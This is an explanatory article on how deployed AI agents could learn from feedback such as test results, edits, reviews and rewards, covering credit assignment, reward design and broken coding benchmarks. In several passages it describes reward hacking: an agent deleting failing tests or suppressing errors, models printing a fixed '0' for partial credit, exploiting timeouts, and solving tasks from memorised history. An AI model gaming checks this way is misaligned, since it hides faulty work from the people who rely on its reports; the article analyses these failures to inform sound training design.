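# Sources of learning signal for AI systems that improve during real-world work

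## What a learning signal is and how a deployed model could use one

A learning signal is any information that comes from an attempt at a task, or follows it, and that a learner can use to do better next time. Examples include a failed software test, a rewritten paragraph, a word of thanks and a cancelled contract. Researchers study the long-term use of such signals under the name of continual learning, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as a model's ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing old ones. This matters in practice because firms now give real work to AI agents, which use a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text) and software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Their work constantly produces learning signals, but most agents retain very little from them.

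The cause is how companies build and release the models. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Once a model is deployed, meaning customers are using it, its weights usually stay the same until the next release. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this pattern "train-then-fix" and observes that most providers of language models train on static datasets and release a new model every few months. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that an agent built on such a model may work through a difficult customer request today and have learned nothing from it when the same request returns tomorrow. A human employee would remember the first time without needing a training run.

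This contrast became a much-discussed problem in June 2025 through the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do whatever work people can.) Patel wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show. The tools tidied transcripts and picked out clips, but he rated their work five out of ten and it didn't improve. His human editors, meanwhile, had become very good by noticing small things on their own and thinking about what his audience liked. He compared instructing a language model to a saxophone class in which each pupil gets one try, leaves at the first mistake and is replaced by another who has only written notes to work from. Patel did see learning within a single session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed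 the model his version, its next suggestions could be good, but the improvement didn't carry over to new sessions. Automatic summaries of long sessions helped little, since his coding tool would often undo an optimisation when the summary had left out the reason for it. This is one user's account of the models of early 2025, on tasks where taste counts for a lot, and Patel later extended the argument to sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per episode or example). But the point about fixed weights doesn't depend on his ratings.

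Companies have reasons not to update a deployed model's weights. Tablan and colleagues write that updating requires training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (new learning overwrites old skills), and calls for a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks each time. They work for The Memory Company, whose product is an alternative to weight updates, so they have an interest in making these drawbacks look large. Behdin and colleagues argue for continual learning but acknowledge some of the difficulty. They report that when the ride-hailing firm Lyft let its system for matching drivers to riders learn in service, its engineers found it hard to trust an algorithm that could update itself and ran extensive experiments before the full rollout. They reply that a fixed model is risky too, because customers, rules and prices change around it.

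A few systems already learn from use. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers take an hour and a half to two hours to release a version and collect data for the next one. The start-up Trajectory, according to Inc. Russia, sells a platform that retrains openly available models on feedback from its clients' own applications. But more frequent releases don't necessarily involve learning from use. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a response to Patel, Nathan Lambert expects companies to release intermediate versions from increasingly long training runs. Customers may think such a model is learning on the job, even if its training includes nothing from their work.

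### Episodes, rewards and two ways of training

An episode, also called a "rollout" or "trial", is one attempt at a task, from the request to the last action. A reward is a number that a person or program assigns to an episode or to a single step in it. Training adjusts the model to increase this number.

Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Behdin and colleagues write the aim of Cursor Tab's training as J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], where θ is the model's weights, s is the situation it meets, a is the action it takes and R is the reward. J is the average reward the model can expect, and training adjusts θ to raise it. Cursor Tab's method needs on-policy data, meaning episodes from the version of the model being trained. Earlier episodes no longer qualify after each update, so the developers release new versions often.

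Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers like the examples it is trained on. These examples can come from an expert, or from the model itself if a judge picks out its better attempts. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the second approach with very small models. Each model worked through 30 tasks a day, and each night the system fine-tuned it on the attempts a judge had accepted. The judge's accuracy is very important because the model learns to imitate any failed attempt that the judge accepts.

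### The forms a signal can take

The least informative kind of feedback is a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment of a finished episode. Tablan and colleagues give everyday examples, such as a customer confirming that the problem is gone, a later check passing, or a reviewer signing off. A score, such as a star rating or a count of passed tests, places the attempt on a scale. It can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, when both would get the same failing verdict.

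A correction is feedback that contains what should have been done, in words, as an edit or as a worked solution. Patel's rewritten paragraph was one. A demonstration also contains the right way of doing the task, but it doesn't answer any particular attempt: an expert does the job from the start, and the learner has the recording. (This makes a demonstration useful before the learner has tried anything, and less useful for finding out what the learner in particular gets wrong.)

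A learner can record more from a correction than from a verdict. Tablan and colleagues had an agent handle simulated bank customers and draw a lesson from each episode. When a failed episode brought only a verdict, they restricted the lesson to a warning about what had gone wrong, because the agent had no way to check an alternative. When the agent also received the verified sequence of actions, it could record what to do instead. A firm can turn every correction into a verdict, since work that needed fixing wasn't right, and every verdict into a reward of 0 or 1, but it can't recover the correction from a reward of 0.

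### An invoicing agent and its signals

Suppose an AI agent maintains a firm's invoicing software. The government lowers the tax rate on some of the firm's goods, starting on the first of next month, and the agent has to change the tax rule in the code.

The agent's first version calls a function that doesn't exist, and an error message appears within seconds. The agent fixes the call and runs the firm's automated tests, which take a few minutes. One test fails because an invoice dated after the change still shows the old rate. Within the hour, the accountant who asked for the work edits the result so that the software rounds the tax on each line of an invoice instead of on the total. The next day, a colleague reviews the code and writes that refunds for goods sold before the change must keep the old rate. Some weeks later, a customer complains about a wrong invoice. After a year, that customer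 decides whether to renew its contract with the firm.

What the agent could learn from each of these depends on how soon the signal comes, how much information it carries, how often it is right, and how easily the agent could game it. The entries on reliability and gaming are rough judgements.

| Signal | How soon | How much information | How often right | How easily gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
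| Error message | Seconds | The place where the program stopped; nothing about tax law | Nearly always, on that narrow matter | Easily: code can suppress the error |
| Test result | Minutes | Pass or fail on each case that somebody thought to test | Usually, if the tests are sound | Fairly easily: the agent can write code that fits only the tests, or alter them |
| User's edit | Within the hour | The result the user wanted, seldom the reason | Mostly, though some edits are a matter of taste | With some effort: work that looks finished attracts fewer edits |
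| Colleague's review | Next day | The fault and often the reason | Mostly, though reviewers overlook things | With some effort: a persuasive explanation can carry a weak change |
| Customer complaint | Weeks | One wrong invoice, without the line of code behind it | Often, but the absence of complaints proves little | Hard, unless the agent can make complaining harder |
| Contract renewed or lost | A year | One yes or no for a year of work | A certain fact, but weak evidence about the tax rule | Hard through any single change |

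The firm cares most about correct invoices and customers who stay, but the signals closest to those results arrive last and carry the least information about the code. An agent could clear every error message in the program and still charge every customer the wrong tax, although error messages are fast and precise.

Delay makes credit assignment harder, which means it is harder to find out which of many actions caused the final result. The agent may have made a thousand other changes between the tax change and the lost contract, and the customer may have left because of the price. Behdin and colleagues concede that rewards in real use can be sparse, late or missing, and they argue for constant learning only in systems that receive a trustworthy signal. They think such a system can sometimes learn despite a delay by comparing how promising its situation looked before and after a step.

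How reliable feedback is depends on what the person giving it could see. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, the agent served simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to change. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The 80% figure will not carry over to other settings, because the customers were simulated and the agent was far smaller than those firms usually use. The same problem should still occur, since even a correct reading of a customer's thanks can't reveal what the customer didn't know. The accountant in the example is in a similar position if she sees the invoices but never the refunds.

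Nearly every signal in the table is open to gaming because it is a proxy, a quantity that people can measure and use in place of the result they want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. If the invoicing agent deletes the failing test, the test report improves but the tax is still wrong. Lambert worries that when the only reward comes at the end of a very long episode, training can alter many of the steps in between in ways that are hard to detect, as long as the final reward goes up. Late results may therefore be unsafe to train on too, even though an agent can hardly fake a year of satisfied customers.

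### Where the learning can stay

The agent may understand the reviewer's comment about refunds and still repeat the mistake at the next rate change, depending on where the lesson is stored.

The most immediate place to use a learning signal is the context of the current session, the text available to the model as it works. With the comment in its context, the agent can correct the refund code immediately and apply the same idea elsewhere in the program. This involves no training, and improvements made this way disappear when the feedback leaves the context (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*, 2026). Behdin and colleagues accept that learning within a context could in principle count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a context of limited length can support credit assignment over a long period of work.

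External memory consists of notes that an agent stores outside its weights, which stay unchanged, and can retrieve in later episodes. Tablan and colleagues' memory system stores each lesson as a rule with a condition and an action. The reviewer's comment would become something like "When refunding a sale, use the tax rate in force on the day of that sale." The system stores each rule with a question that a future agent is likely to ask, so that a search will find it. The agent may write to memory only after an episode has ended and the feedback has come in, which keeps out confident mistakes made partway through a conversation. Some consumer products work on a related principle, and Lambert thinks that a chatbot that can look up past chats, including the times a user corrected it, already gives much of the benefit that Patel was asking for.

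Notes help only if they are good and the model acts on them. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), leading models played an obscure card-based game 10 or 30 times in a row, with access to the rulebook and encouragement to write down what they learned. Their scores didn't rise with practice. A strategy guide written for them added between 2 and 3.5 objectives out of 21, and a more specific guide later added more, so the models benefited more from someone else's notes than from their own. Epoch AI cautioned that a better set-up might improve the results. In October 2026 it reported that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. The low scores from July are therefore out of date as a measure of how well AI can play, but the newer result doesn't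 establish whether models improve from one playthrough to the next.

The third place to store a lesson is the weights. A lesson stored there doesn't have to be searched for, takes up no room in the context, and may generalise. For example, a model trained on the refund case might also handle other rules that depend on a date. But the model may also apply the lesson too broadly, or lose an ability it had before. Kongsilp limited the risk of lost abilities by leaving the original weights unchanged and training only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

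Moving a lesson from the context into the weights is a separate research problem. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) argue in *Language Models Need Sleep* that existing models cannot do this effectively, and they propose a scheduled offline phase for it. Google Research (2026) presented the method on its blog in October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first transfers what it learned during use into new parameters, then practises on examples it generated, all under training rules set by people. The method is published research, not yet a product. Kongsilp, whose models also train at night, says such work deals with what a model does with the things it has seen, and leaves open the earlier question of who decides which of them it should learn from.

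## How much a single result can teach

Suppose the firm's test system reports on the invoicing agent's tax change with a single word, "pass" or "fail". Information theory sets a ceiling on what such a verdict can teach. Its unit is the bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. If an agent passes a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the average information in one verdict, called its entropy, is

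H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

A result with probability p carries −log2 p bits, so less likely results carry more. The formula averages these bits over the possible results, weighting each by its probability. At a 10% pass rate, the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits in a pass | Bits in a fail | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
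| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

An agent that nearly always fails a task learns little from failing again, because the result was predictable. It also learns little from passing a task it has already mastered. A rare surprising result carries a lot of information, but the trainer has to run many attempts with predictable results to get one. At a pass rate of 1%, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no passes, which leaves no success to reinforce.

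*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal experiment with small neural networks, shows how much longer learning can take from verdicts alone. Each network had to memorise one number out of N possible ones. Networks that were shown the number needed two episodes, however large N was. Networks that were told only "right" or "wrong" needed 19 episodes for 10 possible numbers, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. The experimenter also tried to repeat the comparison with a language model, but almost none of those runs learned anything, so the result is only an illustration. Still, some of what the invoicing agent has to know is like that hidden number. If the firm marks reduced-rate goods with one of 500 internal codes, general knowledge won't help the agent guess the right one, but it could learn the code from one line in a manual.

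Richer feedback raises the maximum amount of information a system can get from a single result. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts this maximum at about 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10 and about 17,600 bits for a written comment of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), though most of what a comment could in theory encode has nothing to do with the task.

### One number for many actions

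Reinforcement learning has to convert a reward into a change in the weights. The basic method is the policy gradient, which *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) traces to work by Williams in 1992. After an episode of T steps, the training program moves the weights θ in the direction

(R − b) × [∇θ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇θ log π(a_T | s_T)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and ∇θ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the episode's reward, and the baseline b is usually the average reward the model gets on such tasks. The update makes all of the episode's actions more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below it.

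Suppose the agent changes the tax rule in ten steps. At step 4 it writes code that taxes every refund at today's rate, which is wrong for goods sold before the change. The other nine steps are sound. A refund test fails, so R = 0. If the agent passes this task half the time, b = 0.5 and R − b = −0.5. Training then multiplies all ten gradients by −0.5, which discourages the refund mistake but also sound steps such as opening the right files and running the tests.

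The method can still work, because the undeserved blame tends to cancel out over many episodes. Suppose the agent makes the refund mistake in half its episodes and passes the rest. The mistake then always gets −0.5, and the correct refund code always gets +0.5. The order in which the agent opens two files doesn't affect the result, so each order gets −0.5 about as often as +0.5. But within a single episode, step 4 gets the same value as every other step.

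More steps add more of this noise. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the rule of thumb that the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of steps. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so a 100-step episode needs roughly ten times as many repetitions as a 10-step one for an equally clear estimate. The derivation assumes that the steps' contributions are uncorrelated and similar in size, and that the reward depends only weakly on any one of them. The rule is a rough guide, because the last assumption holds less well when a single mistake decides the outcome, and because the paper promotes a rival training method.

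The problem can also grow much faster than that. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) examines decisive forks in long chains of reasoning and finds that the effort needed to estimate the value of a choice rises exponentially with the number of steps still to come, because a good choice at step 4 affects the final result only if the later steps also succeed. If each step has a 90% chance of going well, ten further steps all succeed 35% of the time, but fifty all succeed only 0.5% of the time. The linear rule misses this because it holds the spread of the rewards fixed. The paper proposes estimating along the way how promising the situation is, which helps only if those estimates are accurate.

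Long episodes can also make training unstable. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), actions that the model rarely takes can produce very large gradients, because the logarithm of a probability changes steeply near zero. A single unusual step can then dominate an update. Intermediate rewards would reduce the noise, because training could ignore any rewards that arrived before the action being evaluated. *The Optimal Token Baseline* calculates that ignoring those rewards roughly halves the reward noise on average. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end.

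*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that agents' episodes typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often total over 100,000 tokens. Many common methods give every token in an episode the same share of credit. Zhang notes that this crude approximation works for shorter episodes but becomes less informative as they lengthen, because dozens of correct actions after a wrong tool call at turn 3 receive the same penalty as the mistake.

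The trainer can find the decisive step more directly by restoring the firm's software to its state just before step 4, running the agent from there repeatedly with each version of the refund code, and comparing the results. Zhang shows that such comparisons give an unbiased estimate of what the choice contributed, provided that everything else about the two continuations follows the same rules. Records of past episodes can't always replace these comparisons. Suppose the agent issues refunds by hand whenever the tax server is down, its log doesn't record the outages, and every refund goes through. Even with a thousand refunds in the log, the trainer can't tell from it whether working by hand helped, hurt or made no difference.

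### Comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of the policy gradient for language models, calculates the baseline b by having the model attempt the same task several times. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the core of the method, which is to subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts at the tax change pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25.

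This corrects for difficulty, since a pass on a hard task counts for more than a pass on an easy one. But if all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every attempt gets zero and the group provides no learning signal. At a 1% pass rate, even a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing only failures. GRPO also doesn't solve the problem of step 4, because it still gives each attempt one number for all its actions.

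GRPO needs repeated attempts at the same task, which seriously restricts its use in a system that learns on the job. It suits replayable tasks, which a trainer can reset and have the model attempt many times from the same starting point, such as work on a copy of the firm's software with a set of tests. A trainer can't reset a phone call with an angry customer or a refund that has already reached the customer's bank.

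### The comparison with next-token prediction

Language models acquire most of their general knowledge in pre-training, by predicting the next token of a text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared pre-training with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (September 2025). He concluded that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information than an hour of pre-training.

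Ord's calculation starts from a model's vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Picking one of them takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can gain at most that much from each token of text. Once it has learned to predict most of the text, the maximum is closer to 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives one pass-or-fail result, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed a million tokens per episode. The same calculation would apply to the firm's agent if it spent a day on a change and received one "pass" at the end.

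Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may learn far less from either kind of training. Much of what pre-training offers is of little use (he mentions the exact wording of hasty comments on a discussion board), while the verdict on a task is nearly always relevant to it. Partial scores could also provide more than one bit. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the areas it covers but little of the breadth that pre-training gives. He also pointed out that verdicts carry very little information when an agent is being trained from 95% to above 99%, which is a problem for anyone who needs reliable work, such as an invoicing firm that could not tolerate one wrong invoice in twenty.

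Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) tries to connect the argument to measured progress. It estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute, whereas letting the model reason for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times as much compute in use. But a constant shortage of information would multiply the compute needed for every gain by the same factor. It wouldn't explain why each further gain takes so much more compute than the last, unless the shortage also worsens during training, for instance because episodes get longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Ord's evidence on scaling reinforcement learning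 came from only a few OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5.

Patel, whose complaint about his editing tools opened the debate on learning at work, split the information gained per unit of compute into two factors, samples per unit of compute and bits per sample. Ord's argument about long episodes mainly concerns the first factor, and Patel added that the second depends on the pass rate. An untrained model that has to name the next token out of 100,000 gains about 16.6 bits if training reveals the correct token, but only about 0.0002 bits, by the entropy formula, if training reveals just whether its guess was right. Patel argued that training uses most of its compute at low pass rates, because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, and so right-or-wrong feedback becomes useful only once a model is fairly good.

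Two parts of this argument are open to doubt. The known scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, and they don't guarantee that pass rates on tasks improve in equal tenfold steps. Patel's comparison also makes verdicts look more informative than correct answers when the pass rate is above 50%. That can't be right in general, because anyone who learns the correct answer also learns whether the guess was correct. Despite these objections, a model still learns little per attempt when its pass rate is very low. Patel's advice to choose tasks that the model passes about half the time follows from the entropy formula alone.

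### Why so few bits can go so far

In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who had at first accepted Ord's reasoning, offered an explanation of why reinforcement learning works even if each verdict provides so little information. Pre-training supplies far more bits, he argued, but most of them concern how some text happens to continue and are noise for the purpose of passing the task. A verdict supplies at most one bit, but that bit is about the result the trainer wants.

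Millidge wrote that reinforcement learning often takes a strong base model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps, with clear gains sometimes after only ten. He also argued that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well, although it provides a signal on every token and should work far better if only the number of bits mattered. He cited no measurements for these claims.

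A single training step, however, can contain many episodes. According to Thinking Machines, each step in training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an openly released reasoning model, used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million episodes. Ten steps of that size are quick compared with pre-training, but they require 5,120 attempts. A firm whose tax rate changes once a year will never collect that many real examples of the change.

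Some experiments support the idea that a few well-aimed bits are enough. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model of about seven billion weights on school mathematics problems while adjusting only 13 numbers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The paper's explanation, which resembles Millidge's, is that repeated attempts with rewards separate the features that matter from those that don't, whereas a worked solution doesn't show which of its details are important. The 13 numbers fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed.

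The size of the gain is less certain. A table in the same paper, which uses baseline scores from another research group, lists the model at 88% on those problems before this training. On a set of six tests, most of them harder, training the 13 numbers still raised the model's average from 40% to 50%, while training all the weights raised it to 55%. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that the pre-training data may have included similar problems. The supervised training used solutions the model hadn't written, so the experiment doesn't directly test Millidge's claim about a model's own successes.

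Millidge concedes that the shortage of bits is real. Reinforcement learning works only when the required change is small, so it fails at tasks such as learning a language from scratch. He agrees with Patel that a model must pass some of the time before reinforcement learning can begin, and he thinks this is why developers first train models on examples of the work they want. If the agent already writes correct refund code in one attempt out of five, verdicts can make it do so most of the time. But it needs documents or demonstrations first if it has never seen the firm's accounting system.

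Millidge's argument also assumes that the reward measures what the trainer wants, and he sets aside cases in which it doesn't. This is a large assumption in deployment. If the firm's tests never check refunds, an attempt that applies the wrong tax to old refunds earns the same reward as a correct one. If the wrong version is easier to write, training will push the agent towards it, and the precision that Millidge credits to the reward will harm the firm.

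## Test results, error messages and tool outputs in software work

An agent that writes software gets more automatic feedback than an agent in almost any other job. When the invoicing agent saves its new tax rule, a parser checks that the code follows the grammar of the programming language. It can find a missing bracket within milliseconds and give the line number. In some languages, a compiler then translates the program and rejects names that haven't been defined. A type checker takes seconds and reports an error if the tax function needs a date but the agent passes it text. None of these tools can detect a wrong tax rate, because 0.7 and 0.07 are both valid numbers.

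A unit test runs one small part of the program on a fixed input and compares the output with an expected value. For an invoice dated after the change, a failed test might show an expected total of 107 and an actual total of 119, which suggests to the agent that the tax rate is wrong. Hundreds of tests can run in seconds or minutes. But they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and the expected value is wrong if the person who wrote it misread the tax law.

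When the agent submits the change, the firm's continuous integration system builds the whole program on a clean machine, runs every test and often checks formatting. This takes minutes to hours. A failure may mean that the new rule has broken the quarterly tax report, which the agent never opened, but it may also come from a network fault unrelated to the change.

Once the change is in use, the program keeps runtime logs, which record what it did and which errors occurred. Over days or weeks, the logs can reveal cases that no tester thought of, such as an old customer record without a country code that makes the tax rule crash. But an invoice with the wrong tax appears in the logs as a success, because the program finished without an error. A human reviewer can notice that the agent misunderstood the request, but may take hours or days to respond. The reviewer may also skim a long change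 and miss the fault.

### Repair during an episode

An agent can use test results, error messages and tool outputs to correct its work while the episode is still running, and a training program can turn them into a reward. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment at Meta that combined both uses. The models solved programming competition problems, each with public tests, whose results the model could see, and private tests, whose results it couldn't. If a program failed a public test, the system added the error messages and failed cases to the conversation, and the model tried again, up to a total of three attempts. The final program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and −1 if it failed any. The model also received a penalty of 0.2 for invalid code. Without the private tests, the model could have copied the expected outputs from the feedback into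 its next program to earn the reward.

Before this training, the models gained little from feedback and often returned the same program after seeing what was wrong with it. The larger one, Llama 3.1 70B, solved about 27% of the problems in three successive attempts with feedback and 26% in three independent attempts without it. Training raised its score with feedback to 40.1%. To check whether the model was using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with error output from an unrelated problem. The model then repaired clearly fewer programs.

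The experiment also bears on Millidge's claim that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning. Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on its own successful episodes, and its score stayed at about 27%. This isn't a strict comparison, because reinforcement learning kept producing fresh attempts while the fine-tuning used a fixed collection, and the models are now old. Separating the tests is still a sensible precaution, and the invoicing firm could do it by showing the agent the results for some invoices and basing the reward on those and others. *RLEF* used a single numerical reward at the end of each episode, whereas a later method called SDPO also learns from the text of the errors.

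### Full marks or part marks

If an attempt passes k of K tests, a trainer can use the fraction k/K as the reward, or give 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise. The fraction should help on hard tasks, where an all-or-nothing reward often gives every attempt in a group zero and GRPO learns nothing. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) also rewards progress made before any test passes. A program gets 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output, after which its score is 0.6 + 0.4 × k/K.

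Suppose the firm has 20 tests for invoices, and the old code already passes 17 of them because most invoices are unaffected by the change. Four attempts at the tax change would then earn these rewards:

| Attempt | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Fraction passed | Staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, but one misspelt name crashes the program | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| No change to the old code | 17 of 20 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
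| New rate for everything, including old refunds | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Correct rule, correctly written | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under both partial schemes, the agent that did nothing gets most of the reward, while the agent that was one letter away from a correct solution gets little or none. Training that compared these two attempts would therefore favour doing nothing.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether rewarding a program for the fraction of tests it passes helps in practice. They trained three openly available models, with about four to seven billion weights each, on 3,521 programming problems. Each run had 768 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, for a total of about 786,000 programs per run. Within each comparison, they changed only the reward.

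A seven-billion-weight model trained with GRPO solved 40.6% of 403 new problems in a single attempt after training with all-or-nothing rewards, and 40.9% after training with fractional rewards. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 57.6% after all-or-nothing training and 55.6% after fractional training. For the smallest model, all-or-nothing rewards were ahead on single attempts too, by 46.4% to 44.2%. Fractional rewards sped up early training for the seven-billion-weight model, but the advantage faded. Li and colleagues also tried fractional rewards for the first 256 updates and all-or-nothing rewards for the rest, without a clear gain.

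Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did produce more varied rewards. In groups where attempts received different rewards, 47% of attempts scored between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of passed tests is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right, because a crude shortcut can pass many tests and a program that needs only a small fix may fail them. When no attempt in a group passed every test, the partly successful attempts pushed the weights in conflicting directions, and their effects tended to cancel out. The problems were short and self-contained, so the result may not apply to agents that change large programs over many steps.

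Part marks can also teach the wrong behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Agnostics* (2025), a model received 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It often learned to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". (Models can also cheat on the tests themselves.)

An all-or-nothing reward gives such programs no credit, but it works only if the model sometimes succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train an agent this way on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source software. The agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the software without internet access, and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The team could not get the training to work, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of the set-up.

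### Why software tasks are easy to repeat

Software suits this training because its tasks can be replayed as well as checked. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a SWE-bench task includes the bug report, a snapshot of the project's code, a reference solution and a working environment. The environment contains the other software the project needs, the commands that run the tests, and scripts that compute the score. A trainer can copy all of this as often as necessary.

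Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that being able to repeat a task in this way, which he calls "grindability", matters as much as being able to check the result. He compares coding with computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications as a person would. The results of computer use are often easy to check, such as whether the right item is on its way from an online shop. But a trainer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why computer use has improved more slowly than coding.

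Developers can build copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. Patel thinks this takes too much labour at present, though he expects rapid progress once coding models can build accurate copies themselves. He says progress may also be slow because models see much less good visual material than text in pre-training, and because an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. Since he doesn't measure these causes separately, the comparison can't show how much of the delay comes from the lack of replayable tasks.

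A copy of a work environment must also behave like the original, including when its tools fail. Raymond Feng's talk *Learning on the job: the future of post-training* (2026) described a training run in which network problems made about 10% of tool calls fail. The model's responses became shorter and shorter, although the reward contained no penalty for length. The model had adapted to the faulty network, because longer attempts ran into more failures and any one of them could lose it the whole reward.

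In another of Feng's runs, the training program discarded attempts that ran out of time instead of scoring them zero. On hard problems, a model could make many slow tool calls, exceed the time limit and so avoid the penalty for failing. An invoicing agent trained on a copy with an unreliable tax server might similarly learn to skip checks that work in the real system.

Turning most software work into a training task requires somebody to rebuild the environment and write good tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) points out that the need for such tests limits how much code is usable for training. It proposes using a reward model instead, a second model that scores an agent's work without running it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with this model scored 3 percentage points higher on a SWE-bench test than agents trained with rewards from execution.

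### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers selected in 2024 after screening out faulty ones. Each problem has tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and regression tests that check that everything else still works. The model sees neither kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138.

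In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't in the problem description, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

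The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were difficult for its model. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

An over-strict test gives a learning agent a reward of 0 for correct work, and can also reward it for remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's later history. Training on such a reward would strengthen the model's memory of one project, which wouldn't help a firm whose code has never been public.

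OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

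Even sound tests leave out much of what makes a change acceptable. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project without further work.

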